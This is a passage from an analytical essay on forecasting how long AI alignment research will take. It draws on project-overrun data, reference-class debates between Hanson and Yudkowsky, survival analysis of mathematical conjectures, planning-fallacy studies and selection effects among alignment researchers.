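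Project data suggest that at least the long tail is thicker than log-normal. Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted both a log-normal and a power law to IT projects that had gone over budget, and the power law fitted significantly better. The difference hardly matters for a deadline at twice the median. About 11% of all the IT projects cost more than twice their estimates, while the log-normal model with *s* = 0.7 gives 16%. But the model gives only a 0.05% chance of exceeding ten times the median, while the fitted power law gives about 1.3%. If time overran as IT costs do, though time overruns seem to be milder, the optimist would have a small but non-negligible chance of waiting more than 50 years.

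The short tail may be thinner than log-normal if part of the work is slow and predictable, as in the Global Priorities Project essay's example. Suppose testing any alignment method takes 6 years, and the pessimist's other 34 years are log-normal. The chance of finishing within 10 years is then 0.1%, and doubling the spread of the uncertain part raises it to 6%, compared with 16% if all 40 years are log-normal. Pessimists who think every route includes slow steps have good reason to expect a smaller benefit from widening.

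### The chance that the answer is never

All these curves assume that the work eventually finishes. Bernhardsson fitted an even more extreme curve to one set of software data by letting the spread vary from task to task. On that curve, one task in 10,000 takes 55 million times its estimate, which for a one-week task is about a million years. He suggests, as a "hand wavy" interpretation, that some tasks are essentially impossible. But the figure comes from extending the curve far beyond the data, so a chance of impossibility based on it would depend on the shape of a tail that nobody can observe.

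It is clearer to give "never" a probability of its own. Call it *q*. The chance of finishing by the deadline becomes

(1 − *q*) · Φ((ln *D* − ln *m*) / *s*),

where *m* and *s* now describe only the cases in which alignment is possible. If *q* is 30%, the optimist's chance falls from 84% to 59% and the pessimist's from 2.4% to 1.7%. However late the deadline, neither can have more than a 70% chance. The mean time is infinite for any *q* above zero, and at 50% or more there is no finite median either, so an estimate in years can no longer stand for the whole forecast.

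An overrun factor can't be used to estimate *q*, because it comes from projects that finished, and multiplying 5 years by even 1,000 still gives a finite time. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had no terminated projects in their data, so *q* was zero in their sample by construction. Counting terminated projects would help a little, but companies cancel projects for many reasons other than impossibility. Widening the estimate can't give us *q* either, since it only moves probability between earlier and later finishes. Someone who puts *q* at 30% needs a reason to think that alignment may be impossible.

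How much experience should change *q* depends on when success was expected. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist both start with *q* at 30%, and ten years pass without a solution. The optimist had put the probability of success by then at 84% if alignment was possible, and so should raise *q* to about 73%, or to 58% after having doubled the spread beforehand. The pessimist had hardly expected success so soon, and should raise *q* only to 30.5%.

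## Whether planned projects are a fair comparison for an unsolved research problem

Besides having finished, the projects in the overrun data had the advantage of being designed before anyone estimated how long they would take. Nobody has a design for aligning superhuman AI. Whether the projects' overrun factor of about 1.5 carries over to alignment depends on why those projects ran late and whether alignment research has the same problems.

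### Why projects run late

Low bids explain part of the weapons record, since contractors lost little by promising too much. Most of the rest came from changes to the design. Marshall and Meckling distinguish errors in pricing the original design from the effect of changing it later. They couldn't measure the two separately, but they believed that pricing errors were usually small by comparison. A guidance system expected to weigh a few hundred pounds ended up weighing a ton, and a programme that had planned for 15 test articles needed 45. Some changes followed unforeseen technical trouble, and others came from the military, for example when it learned more about enemy defences and wanted extra equipment on board.

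Both kinds of change happen in alignment research. Researchers may find a way to make a chatbot answer honestly, and developers may then start running the same model for days at a time as an agent with access to other computers. The researchers then have a different problem to solve because of a change they had no say in. Technical surprises are at least as likely as in weapons development, because nobody has yet built the systems that alignment methods have to work on.

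Integration is harder to judge. Marshall and Meckling don't list it as a separate cause of overruns, but the worst overruns in large IT projects may happen because changes to one part force changes to others. Alignment could have the same problem if a new way of training a model undoes an earlier fix. The problem would be smaller if researchers found one method that worked whatever else developers changed.

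Low bidding is the cause of overruns that applies least to alignment, because nobody is competing for a contract to align AI. But a company that wants to keep building more powerful models has a reason to say it will solve the problem in time. A researcher applying for a grant has reasons both to promise results soon and to describe the problem as large enough to need more grants.

This difference matters because Marshall and Meckling used low bids to explain the bias, not the scatter. If the incentives to promise too much are weaker in alignment, the argument for raising estimates is somewhat weaker, but the argument for widening them is unaffected. Some bias would probably remain, since the industrial laboratory, which had no contracts to win, still typically spent 1.3 or 1.4 times its estimates.

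Schedule overruns are also a poor measure of trouble when the deadline can't move. The military punished contractors more for missing a performance requirement than for missing a date, so a troubled project usually delivered its weapon late, but the weapon worked nearly as well as promised. In alignment, competing developers largely set the date, so a troubled team might finish on time with a method that isn't good enough. Its overrun factor would be 1 despite the failure.

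### Hanson and Yudkowsky on reference classes

People who agree about all these causes can still disagree about whether to use the project data. In 2005, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued with Yudkowsky on a mailing list about whether anyone could take an outside view of when AI would arrive. Yudkowsky (2005) said no in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, because the method needs past cases that are almost interchangeable with the new one. It worked for Kahneman's curriculum because other teams had written curricula. People who have to invent a reference class after asking the question tend to choose one that gives the answer they already wanted.

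Hanson had proposed a reference class for this situation, consisting of events that someone predicted while claiming that nothing similar had ever happened. A forecaster could count how many of them occurred, and how soon. Yudkowsky asked why a forecaster shouldn't use predictions by people whose names end in N instead. In his reply under the same title, Hanson (2005) conceded that people can bias such an analysis by choosing what goes into it. But he thought the inside view was so often bad that even a crude outside view would usually be a big improvement, just as simple linear formulas often beat expert judgement even though the world isn't linear.

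In *Beware the Inside View* (2007), Hanson describes checking a 1,500-piece jigsaw puzzle so carefully that he felt sure many pieces were missing. He overruled the feeling because so many missing pieces seemed unlikely, and only one turned out to be missing. The essay also quotes Kahneman and Lovallo's admission that the outside view "will fail to predict extreme and exceptional events". Someone who thinks alignment is exceptional can therefore accept everything they say about ordinary projects without applying it to alignment.

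Yudkowsky's *The Outside View's Domain* (2008) tries to define where the outside view stops working. In this dialogue, Plato argues that life must follow death because waking follows sleep. His opponent asks why life isn't more like a candle, which burns out and doesn't relight. The opponent would use the outside view for tasks that people have done many times and usually underestimate, such as Christmas shopping or writing a textbook. When engineers understand every part of a new bridge, he would trust their calculations instead. He expects both methods to do badly on a new process that nobody understands well. In that case he prefers to argue about the process's internal workings, because two people can at least test claims about those, and he would draw a conclusion only if the evidence were very lopsided.

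Alignment is closest to the badly understood process, so on this account Yudkowsky's own long estimates should also be very uncertain. The same standard rules out some of his evidence. He has used the AI researchers of the 1950s as a warning, but they were not working on alignment, so their story is an analogy rather than a case from the same reference class.

Yudkowsky is probably too pessimistic about using the outside view for ordinary projects. His essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends it for personal plans and some small organisations, but says it won't work for anything as messy as Denver's airport. The outside view did best in Batselier and Vanhoucke's test on real projects, which differed from one another far more than one year's Christmas shopping differs from the next. Still, success with tram lines and buildings is only weak evidence that it works for problems nobody has solved.

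In *The Outside View isn't magic*, Stuart Armstrong treats the outside view as ordinary induction, in which a forecaster compares projects by features such as budget, staff, aims and incentives. This suggests that a past project belongs in the comparison class for alignment to the extent that it overran for reasons that also apply to alignment. A weapons project that overran because its designers kept changing the design would be a better comparison than one that overran because the manufacturer lied about the price.

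### The answer depends on the class

Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) calls it "reference class tennis" when each side of an argument keeps offering its own set of past cases. His example is whether AI that improves itself will transform the world. One blogger classed this with other beliefs that a new world is coming, which he said had always been wrong. Hanson compared it to the arrival of farming and industry, after which growth sped up, and extrapolated to an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky preferred to compare it to the origin of life and the arrival of human designers. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that it resembled their class.

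Yudkowsky complained that people use the phrase "outside view" to dismiss any further argument about details. Hanson answered in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion and had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length. He saw a continuum between the inside and outside views, and thought it mattered most how well people had tested the concepts they relied on. The two were closer on this than on AI, since both wanted to examine the evidence for each comparison.

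Forecasters of alignment can also reach very different answers by choosing different past projects for comparison. Suppose a team expects to finish in ten years, and someone asks for its chance of finishing within twenty. Nine of the ten weapons with known schedules took no more than twice as long as planned, which suggests 90%. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman recalls working on a curriculum with a team that included Seymour Fox, an expert in curriculum development. They had already written a couple of chapters when they estimated that the work would take about two years. Fox then remembered that about 40% of similar teams had never finished, and that the others had taken seven to ten years. If those teams had also expected to need two years, their record suggests that the alignment team's chance is near zero. Its ten-year estimate would become 35 to 50 years, with a 40% chance of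 never finishing.

A mathematician might ignore the team's estimate and ask how long hard theoretical problems usually stay open. Using the 117-year half-life for famous conjectures discussed below, the chance of a solution within twenty years is 11%.

| Reference class | Result for a ten-year estimate | Chance of finishing within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ten US weapons, time | Median of 15 years | 90% |
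| Curriculum teams, as Fox remembered them | 35 to 50 years, or never (40%) | About 0% |
| Famous mathematical conjectures | Median of 117 years | 11% |

Each of the three comparisons has some merit. The weapons are a small but real sample of difficult new technology. The data on Fox's teams come from one man's memory, but they include the failures that most project data leave out. Conjectures, like alignment, are unsolved when people start on them. Someone who reports only one row has already made the important decision, which is what to compare alignment with.

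Kokotajlo (2021), who forecasts the development of AI, thinks people should stop using the phrase "outside view". *Taboo "Outside View"* lists eight different things he had heard people call an outside view, including extending a trend, deferring to experts and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He objects to the shared name because good evidence supports the use of reference classes, and the name gives the other methods the same reputation. He does not object to the methods themselves.

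One of Kokotajlo's examples is almost the same as the case for raising alignment estimates. Someone feels that things usually take longer than people expect, so they double their estimate. He calls this bias correction by intuition, because the factor of 2 didn't come from any data and the person didn't look for biases in the other direction. Doubling the estimate may still be sensible, but the evidence for reference class forecasting doesn't support it unless the person can say which projects the factor came from.

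A critical reviewer in the comments found the phrase useful and thought it was enough to ask people what they meant by it. Another commenter uses it to distinguish pattern-based reasoning from reasoning about mechanisms. Their objections don't affect the point about multipliers, because a person who doubles an estimate needs a reason for choosing 2, whatever they call the method.

### Problems that are still open

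A list of famous research estimates leaves out problems that remain unsolved, because they have no final duration to divide by the estimate. This makes research look faster than it is. The list also leaves out problems that were solved so unexpectedly that nobody had estimated them, which makes research look slower than it is. The two errors could cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to.

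Statisticians can handle the unsolved problems the way medical researchers handle patients who are still alive when a study ends. A patient who has survived for six years will live longer than that by some unknown amount, and the Kaplan–Meier method uses that fact without guessing when the patient will die. At each death, it multiplies the share still alive by the fraction of the remaining patients who survived that moment.

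Suppose three of five conjectures were solved after 10, 30 and 60 years, and the other two are still open after 40 and 100. Four of the five remain unsolved after year 10, so the estimated share unsolved falls to 80%. Three of those four remain unsolved after year 30, which lowers the share to 60%. The conjecture that has been open for 40 years is then left out of the later steps, because nobody knows whether it will still be open at year 60. One of the remaining two is solved in year 60, which halves the share to 30%. The median time to a solution is therefore 60 years, compared with 30 if only the three solved conjectures are counted.

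For AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, Bergal applied this method to conjectures listed on Wikipedia (*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*). The share still unsolved fell roughly exponentially, with a half-life of 117 years. On an exponential curve, a conjecture that has been open for 200 years has the same chance of being resolved next year as a new one, about 0.6%, or 6% over ten years. Bergal suggests that these times might help form a starting estimate for theoretical problems in AI, to the extent that those resemble mathematical problems.

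An earlier dispute shows how much it matters to include open problems in the sample. In 2010, the magazine New Scientist used 18 solved problems to estimate about a 50% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. Readers objected that the sample contained no failures. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, collected 144 conjectures, of which 84 were still open. They could not reject a simple model in which each open conjecture has about a 1% chance of being solved each year. That model gives an average wait of 100 years and a half-life of 69 years, noticeably shorter than Bergal's.

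They used their model to estimate a 41% chance that P versus NP would be settled by 2024, and called the original estimate of 50% rather optimistic. But 41% is what a constant 1% a year gives over all 53 years since the question was posed in 1971. By 2012 the problem had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years, and the same rate gives only 11% for the remaining 12. The problem was still open at the end of 2024. Anyone who adapts this method to alignment would make the same mistake by counting the chance of success from the start of the field, because that includes years that have already passed without success.

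Neither half-life is reliable enough to serve as an alignment estimate. Conjectures become famous partly because they stay unproved, so both lists leave out easy ones and make the typical wait look too long. People may be more likely to remember old conjectures that were solved, which would make the wait look too short. Hisano and Sornette also found that the number of new conjectures in their data tripled about every 55 years, roughly in line with world population. With more mathematicians at work, a conjecture posed today might be solved sooner than one posed in 1800. Hisano and Sornette concluded that the process had changed too much, and the data were too few, for a meaningful forecast.

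Mathematics has changed even faster since. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model made ten mathematical advances, announced on 1 August, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős. Two weeks earlier, according to Fortune (2026), Levent Alpöge had presented a counterexample to the 1939 Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians took as a sign of what language models can do. The tracker *Erdős problems in the AI era* lists 576 of 1,221 Erdős problems as resolved, though it doesn't show how many of those needed AI. Still, a half-life calculated from centuries of unaided human work is probably now too long for mathematics.

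AI may not speed up alignment research as much as mathematics. Mathematicians can check a counterexample by calculation and use software to check many proofs line by line, so they don't need to trust the AI that produced them. Nobody has a similar check for whether a superhuman system will go on pursuing what its users intend.

### Famous estimates, checked

The usual stories about research estimates are less clear-cut when checked against the original estimates. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, which gave artificial intelligence its name, asked for ten people for two months, or less than two researcher-years. The organisers expected only a significant advance from that work, so the seventy years since then aren't an overrun.

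Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who attended, made a prediction that does allow the calculation. In 1958 they said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, after 39 years, or about 3.9 times as long as predicted. Simon and Newell were building chess programs themselves, so this is a fair example of people underestimating how long work in their own field would take.

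Fusion power has a worse reputation, and there was a clear early forecast for it. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would find a way to release fusion energy under control within two decades. No power station runs on fusion 71 years later, so the wait is already at least 3.5 times as long as he predicted. If one controlled laboratory shot is enough, an American laser facility arguably met his standard in 2022. Some of the delay came from a decision not to pay for a faster programme. A US government plan of 1976 gave different dates for different budgets, with no date for the lowest, and actual spending later fell below even that level.

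By contrast, the leaders of the Human Genome Project declared it complete early. It began in 1990 with a 15-year plan and was declared complete in 2003, for a factor of 0.83. The project already had a working method and could divide the genome among many laboratories, and sequencing kept getting cheaper. But about 8% of the genome was still missing. Another group of researchers filled nearly all of the gaps in 2022, and by that stricter standard the factor is 2.1.

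Thomas Hales's computer verification of his proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, is sometimes described as a success of the same kind, but it may have taken slightly more labour than he estimated. Referees said they were 99% certain of his 1998 proof but couldn't check all of it, so in 2003 he started a project to have computers verify every step. He expected it to need about 20 years of labour. It finished in 2014, and if an average of two people worked on it full time, they used about 22 researcher-years in those 11 calendar years. Hales was also verifying a proof he already had. Finding one took 387 years from when Kepler stated the conjecture in 1611, and nobody at that time had estimated it would take that long.

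Wilbur Wright is the standard example of a pessimist who was wrong. In a 1908 speech, he recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903, so the ratio of actual to predicted time was 0.04. He made the remark after a disappointing season with their gliders, and told the story only after he was famous for proving himself wrong. The story is better evidence that a researcher can feel hopeless shortly before succeeding than that Wright had carefully forecast fifty years.

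Forecasts of AI benchmarks are better documented, because people wrote them down in advance. In 2021, forecasters recruited by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt expected AI to score about 13% on competition mathematics problems by mid-2022, and just over 50% by mid-2025. A Google model reached 50% in mid-2022, so nearly four years of expected progress took less than a year. AI reached gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts had expected this in 2030, and forecasters with strong records had expected it in 2035.

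Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AI models, with varying amounts of human help, solved more than half of the research problems in a test called First Proof. The mathematician Daniel Litt had given AI a 25% chance of writing a paper as good as the best human ones by 2030, and bet against it. A year later he wrote that he expected to lose the bet.

| Goal | Estimated time | Actual time | Factor |
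|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess champion | 10 years | 39 years | 3.9 |
| Controlled fusion, as a power source | 20 years | More than 71 years | Over 3.5 |
| Human genome, by the 2003 standard | 15 years | 12.5 years | 0.83 |
| Powered flight, as Wright recalled it | 50 years | 2 years | 0.04 |
| 50% on competition mathematics | Nearly 4 years | Under 1 year | About 0.2 |
| Olympiad gold medal | 8 to 13 years | 3 years | 0.2 to 0.4 |

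The benchmark results show that informed forecasters can underestimate the speed of progress as well as overestimate it, but they concern what AI can do, not whether it does what people intend. Faster progress may shorten the time available for alignment more than it reduces the work. If advanced AI arrives in five years instead of ten, the chance that the optimist from the earlier example finishes in time falls from 84% to 50%, as it would if the work doubled. The fall would be smaller if the same AI systems also sped up alignment research.

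A writer could use true cases from this table to justify multiplying alignment estimates by four, by choosing chess and fusion, or dividing them by five, by choosing flight and competition mathematics. The cases prove that large errors happen in both directions, which refutes the claim that research always takes longer than expected. They can't show how often either error happens, because people remember these cases for how wrong the forecasts were and don't talk about a laboratory that expected to need six years and needed seven.

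There is some evidence that relying on a few familiar cases makes forecasts worse. *The outside view*, a guide to corporate decisions, describes a 2012 study of private equity investments by Lovallo and colleagues, in which a reference class did better than a few analogies the decision maker already knew. To learn how often research estimates are too long or too short, somebody would have to collect them before the results were known and include problems that remain unsolved. The project data are much closer to such a record than the famous stories are, but they cover work that people already knew how to plan.

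## Whether optimism bias applies to researchers selected for worry

Such a record for alignment would have to come from researchers, many of whom joined the field because they were worried about AI. Someone who expects a catastrophe seems unlikely to underestimate difficulties, so it may seem wrong to raise her estimates as one would raise a building contractor's.

A worried researcher can be pessimistic about some things and optimistic about others. Suppose she thinks that advanced AI will probably end in disaster, that the field needs 40 years to solve alignment, and that she will finish her own project in two. Her view of the world's prospects depends on politics and luck as well as research. Her 40-year estimate is mostly about work that other people will do. The two-year estimate is a plan for her own work, so it is the only one directly subject to the planning fallacy.

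### Thesis students and their observers

The thesis experiment mentioned at the start comes from Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. They telephoned 37 psychology students in the last semester of an honours thesis course and asked when each would hand in their thesis. The 33 who finished took about 1.6 times as long as they had predicted, an average of 55.5 days instead of 33.9, and the other four still hadn't finished two semesters later.

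The students also gave a date assuming everything went as poorly as it possibly could. That answer averaged 48.6 days, and slightly more than half of the students missed even that date. Imagining the worst removed most of the bias but didn't make the forecasts more accurate. The typical error was 23.2 days, compared with 22.6 for the ordinary predictions, because some of the worst-case dates were much too late. A general push towards pessimism therefore didn't reduce the scatter, and a single multiplier wouldn't either.

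In another of the five studies, students said their thoughts aloud while they predicted when they would finish a school project. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for the work and 3% were about possible problems. They also explained why they had once finished a project late, and why a friend had. They blamed their own lateness more than their friend's on outside, temporary causes that wouldn't affect other work.

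People judged other people's tasks quite differently. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students information about 41 others who had a computer assignment due in one or two weeks. Each observer learned one person's deadline and that person's own prediction of when they would finish. Some also saw the person's plans, some saw how long similar work had taken that person before, and some saw both.

| | Average days |
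|---|---|
| Prediction by the person doing the assignment | 5.5 |
| Prediction by observers | 8.5 |
| Actual time | 6.8 |

The observers were about four times as likely as the people doing the work to mention something that could go wrong, but they were no more accurate. They were too pessimistic, by slightly more than the people doing the work were too optimistic.

The overrun factor for the people doing the assignment was about 1.24. Multiplying their predictions by it would have corrected the average, but doing the same to the observers' predictions would have raised them to 10.5 days, more than 50% too long. An overrun factor therefore depends on the kind of forecaster as well as the kind of task.

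The people in this study finished the assignment faster than they said they usually finished such work, so anyone who relied on their history would have guessed too late. Buehler and colleagues expect observers to guess too early when someone works more slowly than usual, so the study does not show that observers always overestimate. The computer assignment was also a small, familiar job, and the observers knew its deadline.

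Still, most estimates of how long alignment will take are closer to an observer's forecast than to a plan. Yudkowsky, as Pope pointed out, speaks mainly as an outside critic. A researcher who directs one project is also an outsider to the hundred others that her 40-year estimate depends on.

### Whether a gloomy temperament helps

Research on time predictions gives little support to the idea that cheerful people make most planning errors and that a field of worriers might therefore make few. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018) conclude in *Time Predictions* that a generally positive outlook on life has little to do with overoptimistic predictions of how long work will take.

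The best-known evidence that gloomy people see things more accurately comes from experiments in the 1970s, in which students chose whether to press a button and watched whether a light came on. The button had no effect, but the typical student believed they had about 40% control over the light. Depressed students were reasonably accurate. Other researchers later combined all the relevant studies and found that the advantage of depressed people was very small. In another set of experiments, neither depression nor intolerance of uncertainty was related to people's estimates of when they would finish a task.

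Optimism bias may depend more on work habits than on mood. *On the distinction between yuppies and hippies* (2006) reports that hard-working, goal-oriented people had a smaller bias in predicting when they would finish an unpleasant task, and people who lived for the moment had a larger one. An anxious researcher could belong to either group.

Worry about the world might even shorten a researcher's estimates of her own work, because it gives her a reason to hurry. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe an experiment in which some participants earned money for being among the fastest to fold a paper figure. Those participants predicted shorter times than the others but took about as long. People with a strong desire for control gave shorter predictions when they wanted a fast result, even when predicting how long a bowl would take to fill with tap water. A researcher who believes advanced AI is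 ten years away badly wants to finish her project before then, even without being paid for speed. The junior alignment researchers in Raemon's puzzle exercise kept trusting whatever assumption their plan needed, which is a small example of worried people being overconfident about their own plans.

The incentive could lead to longer estimates for the whole field. Waiters tend to exaggerate how long customers will wait for a table, since customers get angry when the wait is longer than promised but seldom when it is shorter. Someone who warns the public about AI may similarly think it much worse to be wrong after saying ten years than after saying fifty. She can then give a long estimate out of caution without believing it is the most likely outcome.

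Task size also seems to matter. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's list of common biases includes a magnitude effect, in which people tend to overestimate small tasks and underestimate large ones. Solving alignment would be a very large task, so the effect is a reason to expect even a pessimist's estimate to be too low. But the effect can appear without any bias if researchers sort tasks by how long they actually took, because the longest tasks will include many that unexpectedly ran late and the shortest will include many that went unexpectedly well. Forecasters know only the estimate in advance, so they need to know whether tasks with long estimates usually overrun.

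Unfamiliar work doesn't always take longer than people expect, either. Piano players who predicted how long their pieces would last overestimated by 48% for pieces they had recently learned and underestimated by 19% for those they knew extremely well. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen think familiar music had merged into a few large chunks in the players' minds, so the players overlooked the parts. But in professional projects, where the steps are less fixed than in a piece of music, people with relevant experience usually give longer and more realistic estimates because they see more of the work required.

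### The dispute about optimism bias

Some psychologists doubt that a general optimism bias exists. Most of the evidence comes from asking people whether they are more or less likely than the average person to suffer some misfortune, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. If the answers average below zero, the group as a whole seems to think itself safer than average, which can't be true.

*Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (Harris and Hahn, 2011) showed that people with no bias can produce the same result. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with lung cancer, which about 6% of people in Britain get. In its example, 100 people know their own future perfectly. The six who will get the disease circle +3, the highest number available, and the other 94 modestly circle −1. The average is −0.76, which looks like optimism even though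 everyone answered truthfully. The six would have to circle a number above 15 to bring the average to zero.

Harris and colleagues then ran five studies that controlled for such effects and found no remaining optimism. In two of them, people gave severe outcomes a higher probability than neutral ones. If the same is true of forecasts about AI, people may overestimate the chance of a catastrophe partly because it would be so bad. However, judgements about everyday risks are only weak evidence for this.

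Defenders of optimism bias reply that the criticism mainly affects comparisons between a group and the average person. They also cite separate evidence that people change their beliefs more after good news than after bad. *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (2017) defends this finding and attributes critics' contrary results to flawed methods. Critics later reported the same lopsided pattern for neutral events, which would suggest that the method creates it. But *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* (2023) describes a failed attempt to repeat that result, so the dispute is still open.

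The planning fallacy doesn't depend on whether critics are right to reject optimism bias. Buehler and colleagues compared the date each student predicted for finishing a thesis with the actual date, so their result doesn't rely on students comparing themselves with an average person. Even worriers, who aren't optimistic about life in general, can underestimate how long their own work will take because they think about the plan and forget the obstacles.

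### Overruns among honest estimates

A set of estimates can also be biased even if none of the people making them is biased. Usually, someone chooses projects partly because they look cheap or quick. This favours projects whose planners have underestimated them, as well as those that really are cheap or quick.

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, prove that public works can overrun consistently even when planners forecast honestly. If the forecasts for all candidate projects are right on average, the chosen projects will still disappoint on average, and a stricter choice makes the disappointment larger. Nobody learns what the rejected projects would have cost, so the overestimates among them never enter the record. Flyvbjerg has argued that honest mistakes would scatter around zero, so consistent overruns must come from planners who misrepresent the costs.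 Eliasson and Fosgerau don't deny that planners sometimes deceive, but they claim that a consistent overrun isn't proof of it.

Suppose the true costs of a group of proposals have a log spread of 0.7, and so do the errors in their estimates. Half the estimates are too high and half are too low. If a funder picks the half that look cheapest, three quarters of the funded projects will go over budget, and the typical one will cost about 1.5 times its estimate. In this example, selection alone produces the starting factor suggested earlier for new technology. Selection probably isn't the whole explanation in real cases. All ten weapons with known schedules were late, which would happen only about 6% of the time if each had a 75% chance of being late.

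Only some estimates of alignment effort come from competitions that favor low estimates. If a funder prefers proposals that promise results within three years, the winning projects will probably take longer than promised. A researcher who answers a survey isn't competing to give the lowest estimate, so an overrun factor that comes from selecting low estimates doesn't apply to her answer.

### A field that only worried people join

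People also select themselves into research fields, and in alignment this could make the estimates too long. Suppose alignment will actually take 20 years, and everyone who considers the question makes an honest estimate, with the estimates scattered around 20 with a log spread of 1. People who estimate less than 20 years work on something else, and everyone else joins the field. Selection alone would then raise the median estimate in the field to about 39 years, nearly twice the truth.

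The members' estimates will also be misleadingly close together, with a log spread of about 0.6 instead of 1, because everyone with a low estimate stayed away. An outsider who used that spread to judge the uncertainty would get a range that was too narrow and, in this example, centred on the wrong number.

In practice, entry is less strict than this, and people learn more after they join. The table shows how the members' median changes under different assumptions. In the last two rows, each member makes a second honest estimate from new evidence and averages it with the first on a log scale.

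| Who gives an estimate, if the truth is 20 years | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| Everyone who considers the problem | 20 years |
| Members, if only people above 20 join | 39 years |
| Members, if people above 20 are three times as likely to join | 31 years |
| Members who joined above 20, after averaging in new evidence | 29 years |
| The same members, after those now below 20 have left | 35 years |

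Departures undo much of the effect of new evidence on the field's estimates. In the example, new evidence brings the estimates of a quarter of the members below 20 years. If those members leave, the median among the rest goes back up from 29 to 35 years. At least one real departure, Adrià Garriga-Alonso's, fits this pattern, and a survey of people still working in the field would miss him. People may also leave because they have lost hope, which would remove some of the longest estimates.

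A similar process may affect forecasts of AI. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect rapid progress are more likely to become AI researchers, and especially to work on AGI. In a collection of past predictions, the typical AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the typical AI researcher outside AGI. But AI Impacts concedes that AGI researchers might know more, or might be thinking wishfully, so two decades is roughly the most that selection could explain.

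Alignment research may select for people's beliefs about both how long alignment will take and when advanced AI will arrive. Someone who thinks alignment will take 40 years has little reason to hurry if they expect advanced AI in 80. Suppose that alignment and advanced AI are both 20 years away, that honest estimates of each have a standard deviation of 1 in natural log, and that people join the field only if they expect alignment to take longer. The median estimate among members is then about 34 years for alignment and about 12 for advanced AI. The work would be ready just in time, but every member expects it to be late. Correcting only the alignment estimates would leave half of the error in place.

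This doesn't show that alignment will take less time than its researchers think. The 20 years is an assumption, and the same arithmetic works if the true figure is 200. Worried people may also have joined because they understood the problem better than those who stayed away. Selection is a reason to give the members' median less weight, but nobody can calculate the right correction without knowing what the people who didn't join believed.

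### Researchers who lead their own agendas

A different filter affects people who lead a research agenda built around one approach. Few people will spend years on an approach they think is hopeless. Suppose an approach really needs 20 years, honest estimates again have a log spread of 1, and only people who estimate less than 20 years choose to work on it. Their median estimate is about 10 years. The same people may have joined the field because they thought alignment in general would take about 39 years.

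A joke about an AI safety retreat divides the researchers there into those who thought most safety research was useless and those who thought all of it was. Those in the first group could still think their own work was useful. A researcher can consistently be pessimistic about the field and optimistic about her own agenda. She might think that her agenda would take 10 years if it worked but has only a one-in-ten chance of working, or that it would solve only part of the problem. But if she thinks it will probably solve the whole problem in 10 years, she can't also expect the field to need 39 years.

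It would therefore help to ask alignment researchers for both figures, and for the chance that their own agenda works. The survey would also need to reach people who had left the field or decided not to join it. It would have to allow for researchers copying one another. In a discussion of the field's growth, one critic said that almost all of its new research groups were working on agendas at least five years old. If newcomers mostly adopt an existing agenda, a hundred answers about which approaches are promising may reflect the independent judgement of only a few leaders.

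A low estimate can result from selection or ignorance, but it can also be accurate. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe 35 software companies that bid for the same project, 17 of which had taken part in a preliminary study of the work. Those 17 asked for about 70% more on average, which suggests that the others had overlooked much of the work. But when seven companies bid for another project, the lowest time estimate was 18% of the median, and the company that made it finished on time and did good work. An alignment researcher with an unusually short estimate might likewise know something that the others don't. Past accuracy is a better guide than confidence. Among software developers, those who had been too optimistic before were the most likely to be so again, although chance also had a large effect.

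### Counting the same delay twice

Even an estimate that started out too low may no longer need raising, because the researcher may already have corrected it. Someone who has followed the advice in Yudkowsky's essay *Planning Fallacy* and checked how long similar projects took has already taken the history of overruns into account.

People who know this advice don't always follow it. In *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, Friesdorf (2020) asked 322 people how late they usually finished projects compared with their own predictions. On average they said slightly late, but knowing this didn't make their predictions for a current project less optimistic. In four further studies with 1,425 participants, she had people use a version of reference class forecasting based on their own past projects, which reduced the optimistic bias in three of the studies.

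Buehler and colleagues had similarly found that students who had to connect their past experience with a new prediction were no longer too optimistic on average, although their individual predictions were no more accurate. Raising those predictions again would have made them too long, while a wider range would still have been useful.

Often nobody else knows whether a researcher has already corrected her estimate for overruns. With an overrun factor of 1.5, an estimate of 15 years should become 22.5 if it came straight from her plan, but stay at 15 if it already allows for delay. About 18 years is a reasonable compromise because it is midway between the two on a log scale.

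The mistake grows when an estimate passes through several people. A researcher raises a 10-year estimate to 15 to allow for delay, her manager adds another 50%, and a forecaster who reads the manager's report does the same. The final figure is about 34 years, even though all three allowances rest on the same history of late projects. Anyone who publishes an estimate could prevent this by reporting the planned duration and the allowance for delay separately.

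### Which estimates are too short and which are too long

The worried researcher's two-year estimate for her own project is probably too short, and three years would be a better guess unless she has already looked at how long her earlier projects took. Her fears about AI are no reason to skip the correction. The same goes for a developer who promises to solve alignment by a certain date and for the leader of a research agenda who expects it to succeed soon, because both are planning their own work and have a reason to prefer an approach that looks quick.

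If she judges a colleague's three-year plan and says five, nobody should multiply the five, which may already be too long.

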